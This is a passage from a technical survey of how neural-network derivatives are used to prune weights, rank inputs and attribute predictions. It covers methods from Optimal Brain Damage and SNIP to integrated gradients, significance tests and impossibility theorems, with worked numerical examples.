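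Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, kept the ordinary loss and used its second derivative. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, at a rate set by the curvature. Setting a weight to zero moves it by a distance of w, so the estimated rise in the loss is

score = ½ × (d²L/dw²) × w².

In the one-weight model, the second derivative is 2 and the score is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is exactly the rise from 1 to 5. In general, the score depends on the assumptions that training has reached a minimum, that the loss is close to quadratic, and that the effects of removing several weights add up. Computing the second derivatives takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

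Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting parameters in order of this score raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest ones first, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the chart. The predicted rise in the loss matched the actual rise until they had deleted about 30% of the parameters. When they retrained the network after deletion, they could remove up to 60% with almost no change in its loss on the training or test data. They gave no retrained curve for deletion by size, so we can't tell how much of this success came from the score and how much from retraining.

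Based on the scores, the researchers removed an entire layer from an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters, halving the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misread a smaller proportion of test digits. The scores estimate how removing a weight affects the loss, which can differ from how it affects accuracy.

The assumption that the effects of removing weights add up fails when one weight can compensate for another. Suppose two inputs are identical, each has a weight of 1, and the correct prediction is their sum, 2. The score for each weight is 1, but removing both raises the squared loss by 4, rather than by 2, the sum of the scores. Removing one and raising the other to 2 leaves the loss unchanged. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used the full table of second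 derivatives, including those for pairs of weights, and adjusted the remaining weights after each removal. They reported that Optimal Brain Damage and pruning by size often remove the wrong weights, and that a small weight can be necessary for low error. The full table is large, with about 6.6 million entries for Le Cun and colleagues' network of 2,578 parameters.

Taylor pruning, a later method for trained networks, returns to the first derivative and scores each weight by (w(dL/dw))². Squaring before averaging can keep the first derivatives of different cases from cancelling. In the one-weight model, w(dL/dw) is 4 in one case and −4 in the other, so the average is 0 but the average square is 16. The average square measures how sensitive the loss on individual cases is to the weight, but it no longer estimates the change in the loss, which was 4.

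### Scoring weights before training

An untrained network isn't at a minimum of the loss, so the loss's first derivatives are informative even when averaged over examples. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) uses them to prune networks before training. It multiplies each weight by a switch c, set to 1, and differentiates the loss with respect to c. It keeps the weights with the largest absolute derivatives, removes the others in one step, and trains the remaining network.

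By the chain rule, dL/dc = w(dL/dw), so the weight is still a factor in this score, although Lee and colleagues present it as a way to measure a connection independently of its weight. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes the score as the absolute value of this product and uses it to find circuits, smaller sets of weights that produce a particular feature in an image network. The score is the absolute value of the quantity that Mozer and Smolensky used for units.

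On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method removed nearly all the weights of two small networks at little cost. Lee and colleagues set their results beside published figures for other methods, including dynamic network surgery, which removes small weights:

| Method | When it scores the weights | Removed from LeNet-300-100 | Error | Removed from LeNet-5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
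| No pruning | – | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0.9% |
| SNIP | Once, before training | 98.0% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| Dynamic network surgery | Repeatedly, with training | 98.2% | 2.0% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Repeatedly, with training | 92.0% | 2.0% | 92.0% | 2.7% |

The derivative score came close to the best results with far less computation, but pruning by weight size during training was slightly more accurate. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where removing 97% of one network's weights lowered its error from 8.26% to 8.00% and removing 90% of another's raised it from 14.12% to 14.99%.

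The score was unreliable when the initial weights had an unsuitable scale. Lee and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from a recurrent network, a type that processes its input step by step. When they computed the scores with initial weights scaled to suit the size of each layer, the error after training was 1.80%. With ordinary random weights it was 47.61%. They used the same scaled weights for training in both cases, so the difference came from the choice of connections. They had warned that overly large weights saturate the units and make the gradients uninformative.

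When they computed scores from images of a single digit and plotted the surviving first-layer weights, the weights traced the digit's shape. This is weaker evidence than they took it to be that the method prunes unimportant connections, because the derivative with respect to a first-layer weight contains the pixel's value as a factor. If the software codes the black background as zero, every weight from a background pixel scores exactly zero whatever the network is supposed to learn, for the same reason the weight from h2 did.

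Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, found a more general problem with comparing weights in different layers. They proved that in networks with ReLU-like units, the sum of w(dL/dw) over the weights and bias entering a hidden unit equals the sum over the weights leaving it. The proof needs an activation function whose value equals its slope times the unit's weighted sum, which is true of ReLU but not of tanh. In the worked network, which uses tanh, the sum for h1 is 0.840 over the incoming weights and bias and 1.523 over the outgoing weights.

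As a result, in a fully connected ReLU network without biases, every layer has the same total. If we use the output instead of the loss, the relative sensitivities in each layer add up to 1. The average is then 0.001 in a layer of 1,000 weights and 0.00001 in a layer of 100,000, even if both layers are equally necessary. An analyst who ranks all the weights in one list and removes the lowest will remove most of the large layer first.

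Tanaka and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. Although SNIP uses absolute values, its average score in a layer also falls in proportion to the layer's size. At high levels of pruning it removed every weight in the largest layer, which made the network impossible to train. Their solution, SynFlow, removes weights over 100 rounds and recomputes the scores each time, so that a layer's remaining weights score higher as the layer shrinks. It uses no data. For every path from an input to an output, SynFlow multiplies the absolute values of the weights along the path, and a weight's score is the total over the paths that pass through it. In the worked network the weight from h2 to the output scores 1.5, the same as the weight from h1, because the score doesn't depend on the value of h2 at any particular input.

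In a comparison of five methods for pruning before training, on 12 combinations of image networks and datasets, SynFlow consistently gave the most accurate networks once fewer than about 3% of the weights remained. With milder pruning it was competitive, though SNIP and a method based on second derivatives sometimes did better. SynFlow computes its score without any training images, yet it did about as well as methods whose scores are based on the loss. This suggests that, before training, derivative scores are useful in large part because they keep signals flowing through the network, and less because they find the connections that a particular task needs.

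### Scores from the weights alone

Analysts in ecology and engineering have long ranked inputs by a similar calculation, the connection-weight score. It combines the weights along each path from an input to the output and ignores the data and the slopes of the activation functions. The two common versions are named after Garson and Olden, who proposed them.

Garson's score uses the absolute values of the weights. For each hidden unit, the analyst divides the output weight among the inputs in proportion to their weights into that unit, then adds up each input's portions and expresses the totals as percentages. In the worked network, h1 has an output weight of 2 and incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.25, so x1 gets 1.333 and x2 gets 0.667. h2 has an output weight of 1 and incoming weights of 1 and −0.5, so x1 gets 0.667 and x2 gets 0.333. The totals are 2 and 1, or 67% for x1 and 33% for x2. In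 some descriptions of the method, the output weights cancel out, but the result here is the same.

Olden's score keeps the signs. It multiplies the two weights on each path and adds up the products:

x1: 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2

x2: 0.25 × 2 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0

The two scores differ for x2, which has a third of the importance under Garson's and none under Olden's. Olden's score is the same sum over paths as the derivative in the worked network, but without the slopes. It equals the derivative when every tanh unit has a slope of 1, that is, when every weighted sum is zero. In the worked network this happens at x1 = x2 = 0, where the derivatives are 2 and 0. The logistic function has a maximum slope of ¼, so with logistic units Olden's score is four times the derivative when every weighted sum is zero.

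Away from that point the score can mislead. The score for x2 is zero, but the derivative with respect to x2 is −0.290 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and +0.380 at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The derivative is positive at the second point because h2 is the more saturated unit there.

Mozer and Smolensky found a similar gap between weights and effects. They trained networks with four inputs and one hidden unit on ten cases in which input A alone determined the answer, while B and C were only correlated with it. The average weights into the hidden unit were 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B and 0.83 for C. With a single hidden unit, Garson's and Olden's scores are both proportional to these weights, apart from sign, so B would appear to matter more than a third as much as A. The derivative-based relevances were 0.46 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.01 for C, and removing inputs directly confirmed that only A mattered much.

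### Splitting a network into mechanisms

A network may carry out one operation with many weights in several layers, whereas pruning treats each weight as a separate part. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) used weight derivatives to look for such groups of weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full list of a network's weights as a sum of components, each a list of the same length. Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, each is as simple as possible, and the network needs only a few of them for any given input.

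To decide which components an input needs, the method estimates the effect of removing each one. For component P and one output, the estimate is

|(dy/dw_1)P_1 + (dy/dw_2)P_2 + …|,

where P_1 is the part of weight w_1 that belongs to the component. If the component consisted of one complete weight and nothing else, this would be the absolute value of w(dy/dw). With several outputs, the method takes the root mean square of the estimates. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

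Braun and colleagues tested the method on tiny networks whose mechanisms they knew. One had to compute 100 simple functions with 50 hidden units, so each function used several units and each unit served several functions. The method found components corresponding to the individual functions. When the researchers removed half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the error grew only slightly. It grew a lot when they also removed the components for the active inputs. Some components also helped compute another function, which was more common when the hidden units were spread over two layers.

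They suspected that the gradients were one reason the method worked only with carefully tuned settings, since a derivative can badly underestimate the effect of removing a weight when a unit is saturated. For example, a tanh unit with an input of 1 and a weight of 3 has a value of 0.995. Removing the weight reduces this to 0, but the first-order estimate of the reduction is only 0.030.

Five months later, in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the gradient estimate because, they argued, such estimates often approximate a component's true effect poorly. They also objected that the earlier method needed too much memory, since every component was as large as the network, and that it required the number of active components to be set in advance.

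The new method splits each layer's table of weights into simpler tables, or pieces, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. For each piece, a very small additional network predicts an importance between 0 and 1 for the current input. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between that importance and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact and one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. Training requires the altered network to give the same output as the original and penalises high importances. A piece can therefore keep a low importance only if the output stays the same when the piece is partly or completely removed, alone and in combination with others. Backpropagation still adjusts the pieces and the predictions but no longer supplies the importance score.

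Bushnaq and colleagues reported that the new method did better on all the earlier test networks. On one that stores more features than it has hidden dimensions, the old method had recovered weight vectors with only about 90% of their true length, and the new one came within about 1%. The new method also succeeded on a variant with an extra layer, where the old one had failed, and on a network with three layers of hidden units. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dropping gradients, because the new method also changed the shape of the components and no longer needed a preset number of active ones. In one of its clearest errors, the old method split a single mechanism into 100 parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to that preset number rather than to the gradients.

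The new method still finds pieces within single layers, so researchers have to group them afterwards to recover a mechanism that spans several layers. In the test networks, the correct groups were known in advance. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applies the method to small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Because the random multipliers make training noisy, the paper adds a second run in which each piece is multiplied by exactly its predicted importance.

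## What mathematics says derivatives can and cannot show

Backpropagation computes a network's derivatives exactly, up to rounding, but analysts usually want to use them to answer a larger question. Some want to learn about the process that produced the data, which requires the network's slopes to match the true ones. Others want to know how the network's output will change when an input changes by more than a tiny amount. Mathematicians have proved results on both problems, but these results hold only under certain assumptions.

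### Accurate predictions with inaccurate slopes

Suppose the true relationship is f(x) and a network has learned

g(x) = f(x) + (1/n) sin(n²x).

With n = 100, the prediction is never off by more than 0.01, but the derivative can be off by as much as 100, because the derivative of the extra term is n cos(n²x). Increasing n makes the predictions more accurate but the derivatives less so. The error in the derivative would be hard to detect from prediction errors. If the outcome contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the extra term raises the average squared error by only half a per cent.

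The average slope over an interval is much more reliable than the slope at a single point. It equals the difference between the two end values divided by the interval's length. If each end value is within 0.01 of the truth, the average slope over an interval of length 0.5 is off by at most 0.04. This helps explain why the mean sensitivities in the NeuralSens example were more accurate than the individual ones. SmoothGrad, a method that averages the derivatives at many randomly perturbed copies of an input, uses the same effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs, describes SmoothGrad as replacing the function with a smoothed version. Squaring the derivatives before averaging loses this benefit because the ripple's positive and negative slopes no longer cancel, and the ripple alone has a root-mean-square slope of 71.

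A limit on curvature also rules out the ripple, whose slope changes by as much as a million per unit of x. Let the error g − f have slope s at some point, and suppose this slope can change by at most M per unit of x. The error must then keep rising for a distance of at least s/M on each side of the point, rising by at least s²/M in total. If the error always stays between −e and e, it can't rise by more than 2e, so s is at most √(2eM). With e = 0.01 and M = 1, the slope is off by at most 0.14, provided the point isn't too close to the edge of the data.

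Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1990 that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate a smooth function and its derivatives as closely as desired. In *Neural network representation and learning of mappings and their derivatives*, White, Hornik and colleagues list sensitivity analysis among the possible uses of this result. *Neural network guided adjoint computations in dual weighted residual error estimation* (2021) restates a later version by Pinkus that makes the smoothness condition precise. To match derivatives up to order m, both the target function and the activation function need continuous derivatives up to that order, and the activation function must not be a polynomial. For example, any number of units with a cubic activation function can only add up to another cubic. The theorem covers closed, bounded regions of input space. *Weighted universal approximation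 of differentiable maps on infinite-dimensional manifolds* (2026) extends results of this kind beyond such regions, and to networks whose inputs are functions.

Tanh and the logistic function satisfy the condition for every m. ReLU fails it even for m = 1, because its slope jumps at zero. In practice, a ReLU network's first derivatives can still be accurate. If the network approximates x² with straight pieces 0.1 wide that meet on the curve, its values are within 0.0025 of x², and its slopes between the joins are within 0.1 of the true slope. But its second derivative is zero on every piece instead of 2.

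These theorems only show that a suitable network exists. Gallant and White (1992), in *On Learning the Derivatives of an Unknown Mapping with Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved that least-squares fitting can find one. As the number of hidden units and the size of the training set increase together, the fitted network's values and derivatives converge to the true ones. This result concerns the limit, so an analyst can't use it to determine how accurate the derivatives are in a network with 20 hidden units and 1,000 training cases. It also applies to the best least-squares fit, which a training algorithm may not reach.

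### Directions without data

More data can't correct a slope in a direction in which the data never vary. Suppose two inputs are always equal and the outcome equals their common value. The following models then make identical, perfect predictions on every case:

| Model | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | Slope when both rise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 x1 − 99 x2 | 100 | −99 | 1 |

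The data determine only the last column. The same difficulty arises when the inputs lie on a curve. If every case lies on the circle x1² + x2² = 1, adding 50(x1² + x2² − 1) to a model leaves its predictions for those cases unchanged, but adds 100 x1 to the slope with respect to x1 and 100 x2 to the slope with respect to x2.

The data determine only the sum of the two slopes, so their separate values depend on the starting weights and the training method. Gradient descent, for example, trains the linear model w1 x1 + w2 x2 by repeatedly moving each weight against its loss derivative. Because the inputs are equal, both weights receive the same adjustment at every step, and the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.2, they end at 0.75 and 0.25. Other random starting weights lead to other slopes, always with a sum of 1. A small penalty on squared weights, which is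 common in training, would bring both close to 0.5.

Real inputs are seldom exactly equal, and a small difference between them provides some information about their separate slopes. If x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions of 100 x1 − 99 x2 differ from those of x1 by 99(x1 − x2), which has a standard deviation of 0.99. An error that large would be visible in most datasets. The predictions of 2 x1 − x2 differ from those of x1 by an amount with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which noise could easily hide, even though the slope for x1 is 2 instead of 1.

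In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive a theorem about rankings from the same problem. If two inputs are interchangeable in the data, some equally accurate models will rank one higher and some the other. A single ranking for all these models must therefore either contradict some of them or place the two inputs level. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, but its central argument takes only four lines and they have checked it by computer. They recommend averaging each input's score over many retrained models, which produces ties between interchangeable inputs. For derivatives, an analyst can also report the slope when both inputs rise together, which the data do determine.

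### Saturation and integrated gradients

The remaining problems arise even when an analyst only wants to understand the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Smooth functions can behave almost the same way, as the saturated tanh unit in the previous section showed.

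The zero slope correctly shows that a small change from x = 2 does not affect the output, but it does not measure how much x contributed compared with x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to measure that contribution. They require a feature to receive a non-zero score if an input and a baseline (the reference value for comparison) differ only in that feature and give different outputs. They call this requirement "sensitivity", which is confusing because the derivative fails it.

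Their method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of dF/dx_i over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1.

In the ReLU example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the change in the output. Software approximates the average with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

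The answer depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the ReLU example gives a score of 0, because the whole line is flat. The worked network from earlier, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, gives these scores:

| Measure | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.42 | −0.58 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.76 | −0.24 | 1.52 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (2, 1) | −0.95 | −0.13 | −1.08 |

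The output is 2.02 at this point, 0.50 at (0, 0) and 3.10 at (2, 1), so the integrated gradients scores for each baseline add up exactly to the change in output from that baseline. The score for x1 changes sign because x1 is above its value in one baseline and below its value in the other. An input that equals its baseline always scores zero, so black pixels always score zero when the baseline is a black image, which Sundararajan and colleagues regard as natural for object recognition.

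The attribution also depends on the path from the baseline to the input. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x1, x2), with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline, where x1 is always the smaller, so it assigns x1 the whole output of 1. The Shapley value, from game theory, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect on the output over every order. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is switched, and each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

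They nevertheless argued that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness from other sets of requirements. One of these sets also requires that the scores stay the same when an analyst rescales an input or shifts its zero point. Someone who doesn't accept the requirements has no mathematical reason to prefer the method.

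### Inputs that act together

The slopes for individual inputs can all be zero even when changing the inputs together changes the output. The slope of the product x1 x2 is x2 with respect to x1 and x1 with respect to x2. Both slopes are zero at the origin, but raising both inputs to 1 raises the output to 1. Larger steps in one input would also miss this effect, because the product stays at zero while the other input is zero. The same can happen when inputs are redundant. The function 1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2) equals 1 if either input is 1. When both are 1, each slope is zero and setting either input to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

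The mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope for x1 changes as x2 rises, detects the interaction. It is 1 for the product x1x2 and −1 for the redundant pair. In a ReLU network this derivative is zero wherever it exists, so an analyst has to change the inputs by a finite amount, separately and together, and compare the outputs. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input of the product a score of 0.5 at (1, 1). These scores add up to the output of 1, but the inputs of x1/2 + x2/2, which has no interaction, would receive the same scores.

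### A significance test

Statisticians who fit a linear regression can test whether a coefficient differs from zero by more than chance. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, constructed a similar test for an input of a network. They assume that the outcome is an unknown function f of the inputs plus noise. An input is irrelevant if the derivative of f with respect to it is zero everywhere, which is equivalent to

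λ = the average of (df/dx_j)² = 0.

The test statistic is the same average for the trained network, which equals the square of the network's root-mean-square sensitivity. It is never exactly zero, because the network fits some noise, so the test requires knowing how large it can become by chance.

If an input is irrelevant, any slope the network has with respect to it comes from estimation error. Horel and Giesecke proved that this error, multiplied by a factor r that grows with the number of cases, approaches a random function whose distribution they describe. For large samples, the test statistic multiplied by r² therefore has approximately the same distribution as the average squared derivative of that random function. Under further conditions, they express this distribution through weighted sums of squared normal variables, a mixture of chi-square distributions. An input is significant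 at the 5% level if its scaled statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of this distribution. The factor r grows slowly. With eight inputs and 100,000 cases, it is about 11, while the corresponding factor in ordinary regression, the square root of the number of cases, is about 316.

The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units and bounded weights, where the number of units grows at a limited rate as the amount of data increases. The proof requires a bound on the variety of functions the network can produce, and the known bounds for deeper networks are too large. The inputs must also have a continuous distribution with positive density throughout a box, which excludes yes-or-no inputs and pairs of inputs that are always equal.

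Horel and Giesecke tested the method on 100,000 simulated cases of

Y = 8 + X1² + X2 X3 + cos(X4) + exp(X5 X6) + 0.1 X7 + noise,

with each input uniform between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. An eighth input, X8, had no effect. The true averages follow from the formula, and a network with 25 hidden units came close to them:

| Input | True average squared derivative | Network's statistic |
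|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.333 | 1.31 |
| X2 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| X4 | 0.273 | 0.267 |
| X5 | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| X7 | 0.010 | 0.0101 |
| X8 | 0 | 0.0000042 |

They then repeated the test on 250 simulated datasets. The test detected all seven relevant inputs every time, while a t-test in a linear regression reliably detected only X7, the one with a linear effect. X8 wrongly came out as significant in 35% of the datasets, instead of the intended 5%, when they calculated the limiting distribution with the chi-square formula, and in none when they approximated it with 500 random networks.

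They describe the second result as perfect, but a well-calibrated 5% test should make 12 or 13 such errors in 250 datasets. An error rate of zero suggests that the threshold is too high, so the test could miss weak effects. This simulation couldn't show whether it does, because even the weakest real effect had a statistic 2,400 times that of X8. In a version with correlations of up to 0.5 between some inputs, the test again found all seven, and the error rate was 0.4%. Those correlations are far from the near-equality that leaves slopes undetermined.

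Horel and Giesecke also applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. They trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the logarithm of the price from 68 standardised variables. Of these, 64 were significant. The previous sale price had the largest statistic (1.640), followed by land area (1.615) and the month of sale (1.340). Floor area came tenth (0.0566). The four insignificant variables all described changes in median prices, and their statistics were below 0.00005.

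This ranking deserves more caution than the one from the simulation. The month of sale takes only 12 values, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption of a continuous distribution. The assessed total value, land value and value of improvements are all in the top ten. If the total is the sum of the other two, as the names suggest, the data can't determine their separate slopes. Floor area may rank low because the network gets much of the same information from the tax values.

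In a later version, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024, *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*) avoid the limiting distribution by training a Bayesian network, which produces a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. They draw many sets of weights, compute the derivative for each set, and check whether zero is among the derivative's more probable values. The network can have more than one hidden layer, but the method relies on a simplified approximation of the weight distribution. On the same simulated formula with noise a hundred times larger, both this method and the bootstrap, an older method that refits the model to resampled data, separated the irrelevant input from the others.

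Liu and colleagues' method can also test an input's effect in a single case. For the input inside the cosine, the test often showed no significant effect when the input was close to zero, where the cosine is flat. That agrees with the true slope, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that the input doesn't matter in those cases.

### From squared derivatives to shares of variance

The average squared derivative also limits how much of the output's variation an input can cause. Analysts measure that variation with the total Sobol index, here the input's total share. Redraw one input at random while keeping the others fixed, and take half of the average squared change in the output. Dividing by the output's variance gives the share, which includes the input's interactions with other inputs. Sobol and Kucherenko proved for independent inputs that

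total share ≤ C × (average squared derivative) / (variance of the output).

The constant C depends on the input's distribution. It is the variance for a normal input, and (b − a)²/π² for a uniform one between a and b. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended the bound to many other distributions. The proof uses a Poincaré inequality, which implies that a function of one variable can't vary much if its slope is small on average.

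For the earlier example Y = X1² − 0.5 X2, with standard normal inputs and no noise, the variance is 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. The average squared derivatives are 4 and 0.25:

| Input | Bound | True share |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 4/2.25 = 1.78 | 0.89 |
| X2 | 0.25/2.25 = 0.11 | 0.11 |

The bound is exact for X2 because X2's effect is a straight line. It is useless for X1 because no share can exceed 1. The 94% and 6% from the partial-derivatives method therefore aren't shares of variance.

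If an input's average squared derivative is small, the input must contribute little variance, but an input with a large one may also contribute little. For example, the function (1/n) sin(n²x) with n = 100 has an average squared derivative of about 5,000 and a variance of 0.00005. In the earlier cube-root example, the average squared derivative for X3 is infinite, although X3 accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance.

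The gap can also change how the inputs rank. In their simulation, Horel and Giesecke removed one input at a time, retrained the network, and recorded how much the squared error grew. With independent inputs and an accurate network, this increase equals the total share multiplied by the output's variance. The increase was 0.130 for X5 and X6, 0.112 for X2 and X3, and 0.089 for X1, which had the largest average squared derivative. X1² is steep at both ends of its range, but it falls on one side and rises on the other, so the output varies less than expected from the slopes.

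Lamboni and colleagues compared the bounds with the true shares on a standard test function with 20 inputs, ten of which mattered. For one influential input, the bound was 7.98 and the share was 0.165. For another, both were 0.029. Inputs with almost no influence had low bounds, 0.014 or less for the first four, so an analyst could safely have dropped these.

The derivatives saved little computation in this test. Lamboni and colleagues estimated them by finite differences, which took 210,000 runs of the function, compared with 220,000 for one estimate of the true shares. For a neural network, backpropagation would need only one forward and one backward pass at each of their 10,000 sample points.

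*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) stresses that the usefulness of this screening depends on the accuracy of the inequality. For a uniform input, the general formula of Lamboni and colleagues gives C = (b − a)², almost ten times the constant above. Weighting the squared derivatives by a function of the input before averaging can also tighten the bound. With a suitable weight, the bound is exact for a uniform input with a linear effect. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) continues this work.

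### Impossibility theorems

Completeness made integrated gradients attractive as a remedy for saturation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that completeness also makes the scores unreliable for questions about small changes. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value, have both properties.

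The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution scores and wants to know how a model responds when one input moves within a small interval around its present value. The user might ask whether the output rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. For any two candidate behaviours, the user's chances of being right about the worst-case model of each kind add up to at most 1. A user who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would also reach 1.

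An example with one input shows why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. Model A is y = x. Model B climbs in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give both a score of 1. But as x increases near 1, A's output rises while B's falls. The general proof builds models with several inputs from similar pieces. It can pair any local behaviour with any score, because the score also depends on what the model does far from the input.

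The proof requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the small interval. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight pieces outside it, as ReLU networks can, so the theorem doesn't apply if, for example, the user knows that the model is linear. Completeness still guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline.

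Bilodeau and colleagues show that failures also occur in very simple families of models. One example is the family ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline equally likely to be √0.6 or −√0.6, completeness fixes the score at 0.4a − 1, but the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for 30% of the models.

The theorem doesn't cover plain derivatives, because they aren't complete and don't use a baseline. In the example they are +1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the derivative always shows whether a model responds to a small enough change in an input. How small the change must be depends on the model. The function Cx² has a slope of 0 at x = 0 for every C, but a step of 0.01 raises it by 0.0001C, which is large if C is large. Their proposition, as printed, uses one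 step size for a whole class of models, and no single size works for a class that contains all these functions. A user needs a limit on curvature, as with the ripple, to know how far a derivative is valid.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range to find the true answers. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain derivatives and SmoothGrad were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no better than guessing on images, where each input was a single pixel. The researchers suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, which made their slopes more informative about nearby points.

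Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem when they later describe it as a proof that the two can't coexist. A separate result, which Bilodeau and colleagues attribute to Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, shows that methods whose scores vary continuously with the input can fail as advice on how to change a model's decision. They can fail near the boundary between two decisions, because the correct advice there may have to switch abruptly.

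The theorems still allow a user to test directly whether a model responds to an input, by running it on random values from the interval and checking whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the model's slopes have a known upper limit. Without one, a narrow spike could lie between the values tried. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% changes the output by more than 1%, for a model with slopes of at most 1. About 20,000 runs detect such a response with a probability above 90% and with no false positives.

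## Simulations in which the true answer is known

The theorems on derivative accuracy describe what happens as data and networks grow, so simulations are needed to measure how accurate the derivatives are in a network of ordinary size. Researchers generate data from a formula, train a network on the data, and compare the network's derivatives with the formula's, as Horel and Giesecke did for their significance test. Ecologists have also used simulations to find out which method ranks a network's inputs best. This is harder to judge because a formula has known slopes but no single agreed order of importance.

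### A dispute in ecology

In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on networks that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. They judged the methods by how complete and stable the results were and how clearly they separated the inputs. Partial derivatives came first for completeness, followed by the profile method, which varies one input while holding the others fixed. Disturbing the inputs and combining the connection weights both ranked the inputs well but gave unstable results. The methods that add or remove inputs and measure the error came last.

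These criteria do not measure accuracy, and nobody knew how much each habitat feature really mattered to the trout. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) made this objection in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. They ran Monte Carlo simulations on random data with known relationships and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. Olden's connection-weight score, which adds up the signed products of the weights, had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods, including partial derivatives, scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's score, which ignores the signs of the weights, was the least accurate, although ecologists used it most. Each team favoured a method that its own members had helped to introduce.

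The form of the relationships can determine which measure ranks the inputs correctly. When an input has a linear effect, its true slope is the same everywhere, and a signed score has an advantage over squared derivatives. Suppose the true slopes are 0.4 for X1 and 0.2 for X2, and an overfitted network's slopes have the right averages but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. The root-mean-square sensitivities are then 0.41 and 0.54, which reverses the order. The mean derivatives keep the right order because positive and negative errors cancel, as they can in Olden's score, which is also signed.

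With a curved effect, the signed score can fail completely. Take the network

y = tanh(x1 + 1) − tanh(x1 − 1) + tanh(0.1 x2).

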